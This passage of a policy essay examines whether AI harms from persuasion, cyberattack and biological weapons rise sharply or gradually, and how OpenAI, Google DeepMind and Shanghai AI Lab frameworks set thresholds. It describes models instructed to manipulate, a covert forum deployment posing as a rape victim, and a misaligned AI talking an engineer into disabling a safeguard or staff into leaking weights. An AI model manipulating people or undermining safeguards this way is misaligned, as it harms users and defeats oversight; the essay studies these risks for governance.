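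In this experiment, AI passed the best human persuaders by four to six points, a lead too small to make that an obvious place for a threshold. The change at that level is a larger supply of skilled persuaders. The experimenters paid canvassers £140 an hour, and a canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time, while one AI model can hold thousands.

### Voters, investors and patients

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, tested AI on a harder target, people's choice of candidate in a real election. It covered the 2024 US presidential election, national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. In the candidate experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI system that argued for one of the leading candidates. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*,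 the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Typical advertisements have little effect, however, so the AI's effect may still be modest.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that relevant facts and evidence accounted for most of the persuasion in this study, as they had in the British one. The agreement is reassuring, but Stafford (2025) points out in *Language models are persuasive* that the two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

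These studies measured persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency.

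On public policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when not. In both cases it changed more beliefs and got more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate did not make it significantly more effective.

The results differed in the other two domains. With investments, manipulation strengthened existing views more than ordinary persuasion did, but was no better at reversing them or getting people to stake money. With supplements, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did, and the manipulative model was the best at reversing them. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

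So no single curve describes manipulation. A developer could easily count a model's manipulative replies before releasing it, but on this evidence the count would be an unreliable sign of how many people's minds the model would change. A result from one country or subject is also weak evidence about others. The researchers kept the stakes low because they could not ethically cause real harm, and a model that can influence decisions about a few dollars may not be able to influence decisions about someone's savings or medical treatment.

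### Outside the laboratory

If AI persuades this well, its influence should be visible in politics, but Tadepalli found almost none in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

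Foreign influence operations have done no better. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

The main obstacle is attention. People in an experiment are paid to sit through a long conversation, whereas a voter can delete a text message unread. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

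These figures shrink the result of the worked example, even if the campaign texts all 10 million voters:

| Assumptions | Voters reached | Moved at first | Still moved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Only 1.7% reply | 170,000 | 6,800 | 3,400 |
| Only 14% of the effect lasts | 500,000 | 20,000 | 2,800 |
| Both | 170,000 | 6,800 | about 950 |

The 14% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which questioned 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The assumption that half of the effect lasts is therefore generous for any campaign that ends more than a few weeks before the vote.

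A more capable model would not necessarily reach more people, because platforms and phone companies can block unknown senders and people have limited time. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Persuading the 10,000 voters in the example would therefore cost $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million. The saving is at most about half because the campaign must still pay to find people who will listen.

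Linch considers the field evidence the better guide. His best guess is that AI's overall ability to influence people lies between that of the median person and the median professional. He counts much more than argument as influence, including building relationships and holding attention, and there is little laboratory evidence on those broader skills.

Current use may also understate what AI can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments for r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. In OpenAI's own test, paid raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then ran the model on the live forum without telling its users, and its arguments reached the 98th percentile. Its accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Propagandists would readily tell such lies, which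 ethics rules forbid most laboratories to test.

The forum's users had already agreed to listen, so its results don't show whether AI can get people's attention in the first place. Tadepalli's midterm evidence is also weak, because most of the spending he counts went on advertisements, and conversation was more persuasive than one-way messages of this kind in the 2025 experiments. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. His most informative figure is the low reply rate, because it concerns conversation directly, though it comes from a single campaign in the first election cycle in which such tools were widely available.

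The field results therefore fit a pattern in which harm rises gradually and is still low, but they do not establish how high it could go. Reach could grow quickly if people came to AI systems of their own accord, and hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. A company that biased its chatbot's answers could influence these users without having to contact them first.

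### Whether anyone would notice

Graded harms give ample warning only if people notice the early rise and attribute it to AI. If all 10,000 voters in the example switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.2 points, about one-twentieth of the polling error in the key races of 2026.

Now suppose officials would consider 100,000 switched voters intolerable. That many would move the margin by two points, which is half the polling error. Anyone relying on polls would detect the influence only after it had passed the officials' limit, however slowly it had grown.

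Controlled comparisons are far more sensitive if somebody knows whom the campaign contacted. If a conversation changes 4 votes in 100, comparing about 2,500 people who had one with 2,500 similar people who did not would probably detect the effect. Detecting the same campaign across the whole electorate, where it has changed one vote in a thousand, would take about four million people in each group. The campaign could run the smaller comparison itself by choosing some voters at random not to contact. A hostile government running a secret campaign would have the contact list and a strong reason to keep it secret.

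The people a campaign has influenced can't fill the gap. Unlike a fraud victim, who eventually sees that money is missing, a voter who changed her mind after a conversation has lost nothing she would report. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Manipulated people may feel "played" afterwards, but only if they notice that their minds have changed.

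Even a measured change of opinion would be hard to attribute to AI, because people who talk to a chatbot also read the news and argue with their families. If the AI replaced a human persuader, only the difference between their effects counts as uplift. According to the 2026 results, an AI system that takes over a canvasser's text conversations adds 5.9 points to the 6.9 the canvasser would have achieved. If nobody would otherwise have contacted the voter, all 12.8 points are due to AI.

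Officials would also have to agree that the change was harmful, and people who accept that AI moved a given number of voters can still disagree about that. A shift in votes benefits one side, whose supporters may see it as the result of good arguments. Stafford's article is subtitled "and that's a good thing", and in an earlier experiment that Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that persisted two months later.

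Laboratory tests partly make up for this. Like simulated intrusions, they measure capability before it does much damage, and they have shown a rising trend in persuasion since 2025. But while a model either completes a simulated intrusion or does not, a persuasion experiment measures an effect in points, and nobody has established how many points are dangerous. Linch and Tadepalli read the same experiments and trust the field evidence more, while Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether safeguards can keep up to be among the most important open questions. In late 2026, the two groups would have given a government different answers about whether it had received a warning.

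### Where a jump could come from

The experiments cover ordinary people, single conversations and present-day models. A sharp threshold could lie outside that range.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI system might become substantially more persuasive than any human through honest argument alone. It could be much better than people at finding actions that benefit both sides, and it could then present true evidence that they do. It would still need its listeners' attention, which it could earn with a record of good advice. Such persuasion can harm others, just as a bribe benefits the person who pays it and the official who takes it but harms the public.

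Repetition might also make harm rise more steeply. If the effects of single conversations fade but those of weekly ones accumulate, fading would no longer limit the total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might have "very strange outcomes". AI has arguably reached superhuman persuasion in text conversations with strangers, but few such outcomes have followed so far.

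Harm from persuasion could rise more sharply when the target is a single person in a key position, such as an engineer who can switch off a safeguard or a minister who can sign an order. Averages across thousands of voters are a poor guide to such a case, because the harm depends on one decision. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI system could work on the target, the target's allies and constituents, and nearly all the information the target sees.

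How this harm rises with persuasive ability depends on how many people could do what the persuader wants. Suppose that any one of 100 employees could leak a company's model weights. If a persuader has an independent 0.1% chance of success with each of them, the chance that at least one gives in is 9.5%. At 1% each it is 63%, and at 5% it is 99%. Unlike an attack in which every step must succeed, this one needs only a single success, so severe harm begins at a level of persuasion that would look negligible in a survey.

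If an organisation's rules require five people to agree, the chances of persuading each one multiply, as they do in an attack where every step must succeed. A persuader with a 50% chance with each person persuades all five 3% of the time, and one with a 90% chance does so 59% of the time. The rule makes the harm much rarer when AI is less persuasive, but makes it rise more abruptly once AI becomes very persuasive. These figures assume that the five people decide independently, and an AI system that advises all of them would undermine that assumption.

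Nobody has measured these chances. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge gave only a little protection. Senior officials also have advisers who disagree with one another, and they face consequences that a paid survey participant does not. But where one person's decision is enough to cause harm, an organisation may notice nothing until an attempt succeeds, unless it keeps and reads records of what its staff discuss with AI systems.

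## How the shape changes from single events to whole societies

The harm curves so far mostly describe a single event, such as one break-in at one company or one conversation with one voter. Governments have to deal with the total harm across a society, which can follow a differently shaped curve. Harm can rise smoothly when added up over thousands of events, even if each event has a sharp threshold. Small shifts in the opinions of thousands of voters can also change the result of an election.

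### Thresholds that differ from person to person

Toxicologists have studied this kind of adding up for decades. The body can often break down a small dose of a poison or repair the damage, so a person stays well until the dose passes a threshold and then falls ill. If five workers have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 milligrams, each falls ill abruptly, but the number of ill workers rises by one with each extra milligram. Among 5,000 workers with similarly varied thresholds, the number would rise almost smoothly.

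According to the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risk, the shape of a population's curve at low doses depends on what else affects people's health. If a chemical adds to exposures or diseases that are already common, some people are close to their thresholds before the first dose, so even a small dose makes a few of them ill and the curve rises from the start. If the chemical acts independently of that background, hardly anyone begins near their threshold, and low doses make a negligible number of people ill. Deaths from fine particles in polluted air may show no threshold across a population, partly because many people already have heart or lung disease.

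Toxicologists disagree about how often the curve rises from the start. Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, object to regulators' default assumption that any dose does some harm, because research keeps finding chemicals with thresholds. Their objection is a reason to check for a background in each case, but varied thresholds still add up to a smooth total.

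The more people vary in sensitivity, the more gradually the total number affected rises with dose. The National Research Council describes one estimate, based mostly on clinical data, that a person at the 98th percentile of sensitivity reacts to about a ninth of the dose that affects the median person. With that much variation, the dose that affects 90% of people is about 17 times the dose that affects 10%.

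### Targets that differ in hardness

Computer networks also vary in how well they are defended. Some companies have not updated their software for years, while others have staff watching for intruders day and night. A target's *hardness* is the capability an AI system needs to break into it. Each target has its own sharp threshold, so targets become vulnerable in order of hardness as the best available system improves.

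Suppose capability doubles every four months. If the middle 80% of targets span a factor of 1.5 in hardness, they all become vulnerable in 0.58 doublings, or about 2 months. If they span a factor of 100, this takes 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months.

The formula for steepness fits this case exactly if hardness follows a particular bell-shaped curve (the logistic distribution) on a logarithmic scale. The formula then gives the share of targets that are vulnerable at capability c. As that share rises from 10% to 90%, its ratio to the remaining share grows from 1/9 to 9, which is 81-fold, so capability must grow by a factor of 81^(1/n). The steepness of the total is therefore

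n = ln(81) / ln(spread)

where the spread is the factor that separates the ends of the middle 80%.

| Spread of the middle 80% | Time until all of them are vulnerable | Steepness n of the total | Warning interval (1% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 10.8 | 1.3 months |
| 17 (people's sensitivity to chemicals) | 16 months | 1.6 | 8.9 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 0.95 | 14.5 months |

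Each target in this table has an equally abrupt threshold, so the steepness of the total depends only on how alike the targets are. For a six-month response to be fast enough, the thresholds of the middle 80% of targets would have to span a factor of nearly seven.

Nobody has measured this spread for real networks, and AISI's practice network gives the threshold for only one network. Two results do give a rough lower limit on the spread. A model first completed AISI's network in April 2026, and in September Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra still failed against fully hardened targets. The easy and hard ends are therefore at least five months apart, which is a factor of at least 2.4 at a four-month doubling time.

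The number of vulnerable targets is also an imperfect measure of harm. Small businesses tend to be easier to attack than banks but have less to steal, so losses may rise later than the number of victims. Defenders' use of AI also changes how much targets differ in vulnerability. In the GovAI report *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) expect the benefit of defensive AI to be uneven, because large companies and rich countries account for most security spending. If banks become harder to attack and small clinics do not, total harm will rise more gradually, but the clinics will suffer first.

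### Cybercrime losses are already continuous

In toxicology, the curve rises from the start if there is a background, and cybercrime has a very large one. The estimate of $500 billion a year mentioned earlier comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, who divide it into about $200 billion in losses and repairs at businesses and public bodies, $200 billion in losses by individuals and $100 billion in spending on prevention.

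Most of this harm is ordinary, as the business figure shows. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or damaged files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is about $730 each. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, then scaled it up to the British economy and the world. By contrast, high estimates of the damage from WannaCry, a 2017 attack that spread by itself between computers, are about $10 billion, or 2% of the estimated yearly total.

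A total made up of many small events varies little from year to year. If a country expects 10,000 similar, independent incidents a year, chance typically moves the total by about 1%, whereas if it expects one, more than a third of years will have none. Real totals vary more than this because incidents differ in size and sometimes come in waves, but they are never close to zero. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025, with fraud accounting for 85% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

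Because criminals are already active, even a small improvement in their tools adds victims. Suppose 10,000 companies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of hardness from 1 to 100. Criminals with a capability of 10 can already break into half of them. An AI system that raises their capability by 10% makes about 200 more companies vulnerable. If their capability were 0.5, the same improvement would make no company vulnerable.

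AI-related losses are already visible, which is evidence against the first premise of the argument about sharp harms, that harm stays near zero until AI systems reach a certain capability. According to PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing, the FBI counted these losses separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

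A large increase would not need a new kind of attack either. On the central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, and a 2% rise would add $10 billion. Slightly better versions of existing frauds could cause either increase.

But losses give poor warning. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. This undermines the second premise of the argument about graded harms, that people notice the early rise and attribute it to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% from 2024 to 2025, but part of that rise could be due to a larger share of victims complaining. In 2016 the head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10% to 12% of victims complained. If the share rose from 10% to 12.6%, reported losses would rise 26% with no increase in crime. Even if all the losses reported as AI-related were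 new in 2025, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise, although victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

Estimates of the worldwide total are too uncertain to settle the question. Lukosiute and colleagues base their estimate of individual losses on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults covering six kinds of crime. They assume that these make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but also give a more recent share of 14%. Using 14% would raise individual losses from about $200 billion to about $440 billion, an increase more than twice the $100 billion that a 20% rise would add.

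Other totals differ even more. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) cites estimates that scams cost $500 billion or more a year, about as much as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. Reported scam losses were $15.9 billion. The publisher Cybersecurity Ventures puts the cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security companies gain publicity from large figures. They also describe a model from the research organisation RAND that reached $10.1 trillion by treating all assets, including cornfields, as open to attack.

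They recommend watching signs closer to the criminals, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud gangs. A permanent panel of experts would review these signs and judge whether AI had raised losses in a given category by, say, 20%. If a gang that used to recruit hundreds of people to write messages stopped recruiting but kept sending as many messages, the panel would have evidence of AI's effect before the effect appeared in loss estimates.

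### Gradual influence and sudden outcomes

With persuasion, the change of shape can go the other way, because some decisions are made by counting votes. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 Bush voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won.

The influence campaign in the earlier example changed 10,000 votes in a country of 10 million voters, which moves the margin by 20,000. If the other side would have won by 25,000, the campaign doesn't change the result. In persuasion tests, one version of GPT-4o was 36% more effective than another. A campaign that improved by the same amount would move the margin by 27,200 and change the government. The number of votes changed grows gradually, but the harm jumps from almost nothing to a stolen election once the campaign overcomes the other side's lead.

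Across many elections the harm is graded again. If the campaign's favoured candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere between 10 points behind and 10 points ahead, moving the margin by 0.2 points changes the result in 1% of elections, and moving it by 0.4 points changes 2%. Someone might see the trend after observing hundreds of similar elections, but a country that elects a government every four years would take centuries to hold that many.

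In a bank run, withdrawals can cause more withdrawals, so a slightly more convincing rumour can destroy the bank. Suppose a bank keeps 10% of its customers' deposits in cash and has lent out the rest. If a false rumour leads customers with 9% of the deposits to withdraw their money, the bank pays them all and the rumour may fade. If it leads customers with 11% to withdraw, the bank runs out of cash. Customers who never believed the rumour then have good reason to withdraw too, because those who wait may not be paid.

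A run can also happen faster than any new safeguard could be built. In March 2023, after real losses started a run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Deposit insurance works even if nobody detects the rumour, because customers whose money is guaranteed have little reason to join a run.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a more general mechanism in 1978. In his model of a riot, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. In one example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

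If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person acts. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds. A persuader who lowered that person's threshold back to 1 would turn a broken window into a riot of 100 people.

A more realistic crowd, whose thresholds do not form a perfect ladder, can behave in the same way. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people in 100 end up joining if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 12.5. The jump occurs at about 12.2, where there are just enough people with low thresholds to keep the chain going.

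Here, more variation in people's thresholds causes the jump, whereas more variation in how hard networks are to break into makes total harm rise more gradually. This is because each rioter makes the next person more likely to join, while a break-in at one company usually does nothing to weaken another. An AI system could also start a riot without changing anyone's threshold, for example by using fake accounts to make five participants look like fifty. Everyone whose threshold lay between those numbers would then join.

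Small early effects therefore give little warning of such outcomes. For better warning, officials would need to know how close the election is, how much cash the bank holds or how many people are waiting for others to act first. They can measure some of these, such as the bank's cash, without knowing anything about AI.

### What makes the total sharp again

The smooth total for cyberattack depends on the assumptions that targets differ and that one break-in does not lead to another. The first assumption fails when targets share software. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year, so the expected number is 10. If the companies use unrelated software, the chance of a year with no break-ins is less than 1 in 20,000. If they all depend on one program whose failure exposes them all, there is a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected harm is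 the same in both cases, but only the companies with unrelated software would have small losses first.

The faulty CrowdStrike update mentioned earlier showed how large such a failure can be when it accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can protect every user, but only if they install it. WannaCry used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a repair about two months before the attack.

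WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so its break-ins can't be assumed to be separate events. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers develop worms that damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did, and notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber skills would lead to harm.

A worm has an epidemic threshold, as a pathogen does. Suppose each infected computer contacts 20 others before its owner removes the worm. If 4% of computers are vulnerable, each infection causes 0.8 new ones on average, and an outbreak that starts on one computer infects about five in total, on average, before dying out. If 6% are vulnerable, each infection causes 1.2 new ones on average, and an outbreak can reach nearly a third of all vulnerable computers.

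In the past, differences in software between computers have limited worms, because each worm could attack only the weaknesses its designer had chosen. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that AI could remove this limit, although according to Scientific American their prototype existed only in an isolated virtual environment.

Some targets are also so important that one successful attack would do more harm than years of ordinary crime. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on the US power grid, which describes a catastrophic attack as one that blacks out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. We can't tell how likely such an attack is from a steady record of small losses.

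Finally, a developer can release a model to all its users on the same day. Suppose the release doubles the capability available to criminals when about half of all targets are already vulnerable. If the capability needed to attack the middle 80% of targets varies by a factor of 100, about another 16% of all targets become vulnerable at once. If it varies by a factor of 1.5, nearly all of the remaining half do. Criminals take different amounts of time to learn to use a new model, which spreads the damage over time, but a ready-made tool built on the model would shorten that delay.

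Simultaneous release matters for persuasion too. Rival campaigns push voters in different directions, so their effects partly cancel, but a biased update to a popular chatbot would push all its users in the same direction from the same day.

### The three domains compared

The harm from biological weapons does not smooth out when added up across a society, because there are too few attacks and, unlike in cybercrime, no steady background of them for AI to add to.

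For each domain, the table gives the shape of a single event, the shape of the total, and the argument that each shape weakens. "No warning" refers to the argument about sharp harms, and "ample warning" refers to the argument about graded harms. The premise numbers match the original lists.

| Domain | Single event | Total across a society |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Sharp when an AI system attacks one network unaided. Weakens "ample warning" (premise 1). | Gradual when targets differ in hardness, sudden when they share software or a worm spreads. The gradual part weakens "no warning" (premise 1). The sudden part weakens "ample warning" (premise 1), as does poor loss data (premise 2). |
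| Biological weapons | Sharp at viability and again at the epidemic threshold. Weakens "ample warning" (premise 1). | Zero in most years, with rare and very large events. Weakens "ample warning" (premise 2), because there is no early harm to notice. |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Graded, since a conversation moves opinion by a few points. Weakens "no warning" (premise 1). | Graded in opinions, sudden in close elections, bank runs and crowds. The graded part weakens "no warning" (premise 1). The sudden part weakens "ample warning" (premises 1 and 3). |

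## Where safety frameworks draw lines, and whether groups act on them

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add once a model has them. Each company has to decide where to set its capability thresholds. How sharply harm rises with capability affects how well the company can defend its choice and whether its rivals have any reason to respect the same thresholds.

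### Why a line is easier to defend on a steep curve

A regulator who wants to limit a graded harm has no obvious place to draw the line, as in the ancient Greek puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. If a campaign that changes 10,000 votes becomes 1% more effective, it changes 10,100. Nobody could convincingly call the smaller number tolerable and the larger one intolerable, but after 70 such improvements the campaign changes about 20,000.

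People who disagree about how much harm to tolerate can more easily agree on a capability threshold when harm rises steeply with capability. Suppose one official would accept up to 1% of the maximum harm and another up to 10%, and each sets the threshold where the worked formula reaches that level. With a steepness of n = 10, the lenient official's threshold is only 27% higher than the strict official's. With n = 1, it is 11 times as high.

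The ratio between the two lines also determines how much warning officials get, so they have the least time in the cases where they agree most easily. They also need to know where harm rises steeply, but they have to guess this for harms that have never happened.

An arbitrary line can still be useful. A car at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a town with a limit of 50 is safer than a town with none, because drivers know the limit and the police can enforce it. Writers of safety frameworks have to persuade colleagues, competitors and critics to accept a similarly arbitrary limit, even though it often means delaying a product.

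### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. The right-hand column below applies them to persuasion, using the laboratory and field evidence described earlier.

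| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion does |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would cause severe harm | Passes, for example through a close election or one official with great power |
| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for that harm | Weak, because tests measure shifts of opinion that fade and that depend on getting attention |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Disputed, since nobody agrees on the price of a stolen election |
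| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of 2021 | Partly, since AI makes influence cheaper but did not invent it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Mixed, since opinions drift slowly but an election result stands |

OpenAI requires all five. It did not say in the framework which of them persuasion fails.

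The strongest case against including persuasion concerns the requirement that a risk be measurable. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended OpenAI on this ground, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The experiments partly support him, because a model's effect in a conversation with a paid participant is weak evidence of how many voters it would reach.

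Biological risk does not comfortably meet the criterion either, because models that scored high on written tests did not help novices much in the laboratory. OpenAI kept the category anyway, so it evidently accepts poor measurement when the possible harm is an epidemic.

The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion concerns how harm unfolds once it begins. It does not require a sharp threshold in capability, but in practice it favours harms that happen as single events. This seems sensible, because if a harm is slow and repairable, society can respond after seeing the first damage, and a developer has less need to act in advance. But this argument that graded harms give ample warning assumes people would notice the early rise, which is its weakest premise in the case of persuasion. A criterion based on whether people would detect the harm in time would have made a stronger case for including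 persuasion on the list.

OpenAI does not apply the criterion strictly to cyberattack. A model can reach its High level for cybersecurity by automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", and the framework describes the danger as growth in the volume of existing attacks. That harm is largely graded and would mostly consist of many ordinary thefts. The wording also leaves room for dispute about when a target counts as reasonably hardened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that otherwise prefers the 2025 version to its predecessor, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

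### How persuasion left the list

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each category on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI said at the time that tracking gradations of risk would help it get ahead of escalating threats and match its safeguards to each level. A scale with several levels suits a graded harm because the response can grow with the danger instead of depending on a single cutoff.

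In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It also removed the low and medium levels for every category, saying they had played no part in its work. It gave three reasons for removing persuasion. Its usage rules already forbid using its products to manipulate political views. Many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for labelling where digital content comes from, which OpenAI supports. And the framework covers only severe harms that fit its criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI will continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations.

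One critic told Fortune that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, accepted that society needs to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused the company. It pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would plainly be a severe danger, whether or not a chatbot that moves opinion by ten points is one.

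Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different parts of the curve. Usage rules and investigations are a reasonable response to gradual influence on voters, which a developer can observe in its own products as it happens, but a poor one to a model that could talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard, since the first success may do the damage. The old Critical level covered that possibility, and the 2025 version does not. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", the risks it studies until they are ready for tracking.

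OpenAI brought persuasion back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability tiers for cyberattack and three for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

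An AI company can monitor for influence campaigns by examining conversations on its own service, whereas a government that suspects a campaign does not know whom it contacted. But the company cannot tell whether those conversations changed anyone's vote, and it cannot monitor downloaded models running on other people's computers.

The legal document's definition of its subject also fits sharp harms better than graded ones. Its limits resemble those of the Californian and New York laws, but it applies them to harm "arising from a single incident". A 2% rise in worldwide cybercrime would cost ten times the $1 billion limit, but it would consist of many thousands of small thefts, none of which would come near the limit.

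### What other frameworks do

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold for severe harm, for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result.

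The definition contains no number, so an outsider could not tell from the published experiments whether a model that moves opinion by 13 points meets it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes the level as exploratory and subject to substantial change.

Google is unusually open about how the speed of a harm affects its precautions. For each capability level, it recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights against theft. It argues against very costly protection for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society can defend itself. It makes a similar argument for cyberattack, citing automated defence and social adaptation. All three kinds of misuse get the same recommended level of security, so the slower pace of harm explains why Google does not recommend more protection for manipulation, but does not lead it to recommend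 less than for the other two.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and concern harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches one, Google follows a smaller version of the process for critical levels, in which it carries out an assessment, applies proportionate safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google set tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that could evade human oversight. It set none for manipulation or cyberattack, though it may add more levels.

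The gap is odd, because a series of levels is most useful for a harm that increases gradually. For biological weapons, the two levels differ only in the size of the harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI welcomes the earlier level but notes that Google never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm. Much of that difference may depend on how well the pathogen spreads rather than on AI, so one model could cross both levels at the same time.

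The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, published a framework in 2025 that divides risk into three zones. In the green zone, below a "yellow line", a developer may release a model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, between that line and a "red line", it must strengthen safeguards and control access. Beyond the red line, it must suspend development or release. When the laboratory applied the framework to leading models in July 2025, none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. This fits a sharp threshold for cyberattack and a graded one for persuasion, since models could already shift people's opinions but still failed to complete whole intrusions. But with most models already in the yellow zone for persuasion, the zone no longer helps distinguish which of them are more dangerous.

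| Framework | Manipulation | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Nothing since April 2025 | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Listed, without tiers | Three tiers |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | One exploratory critical level | One critical level, no tracked level |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yellow and red lines | Yellow and red lines |

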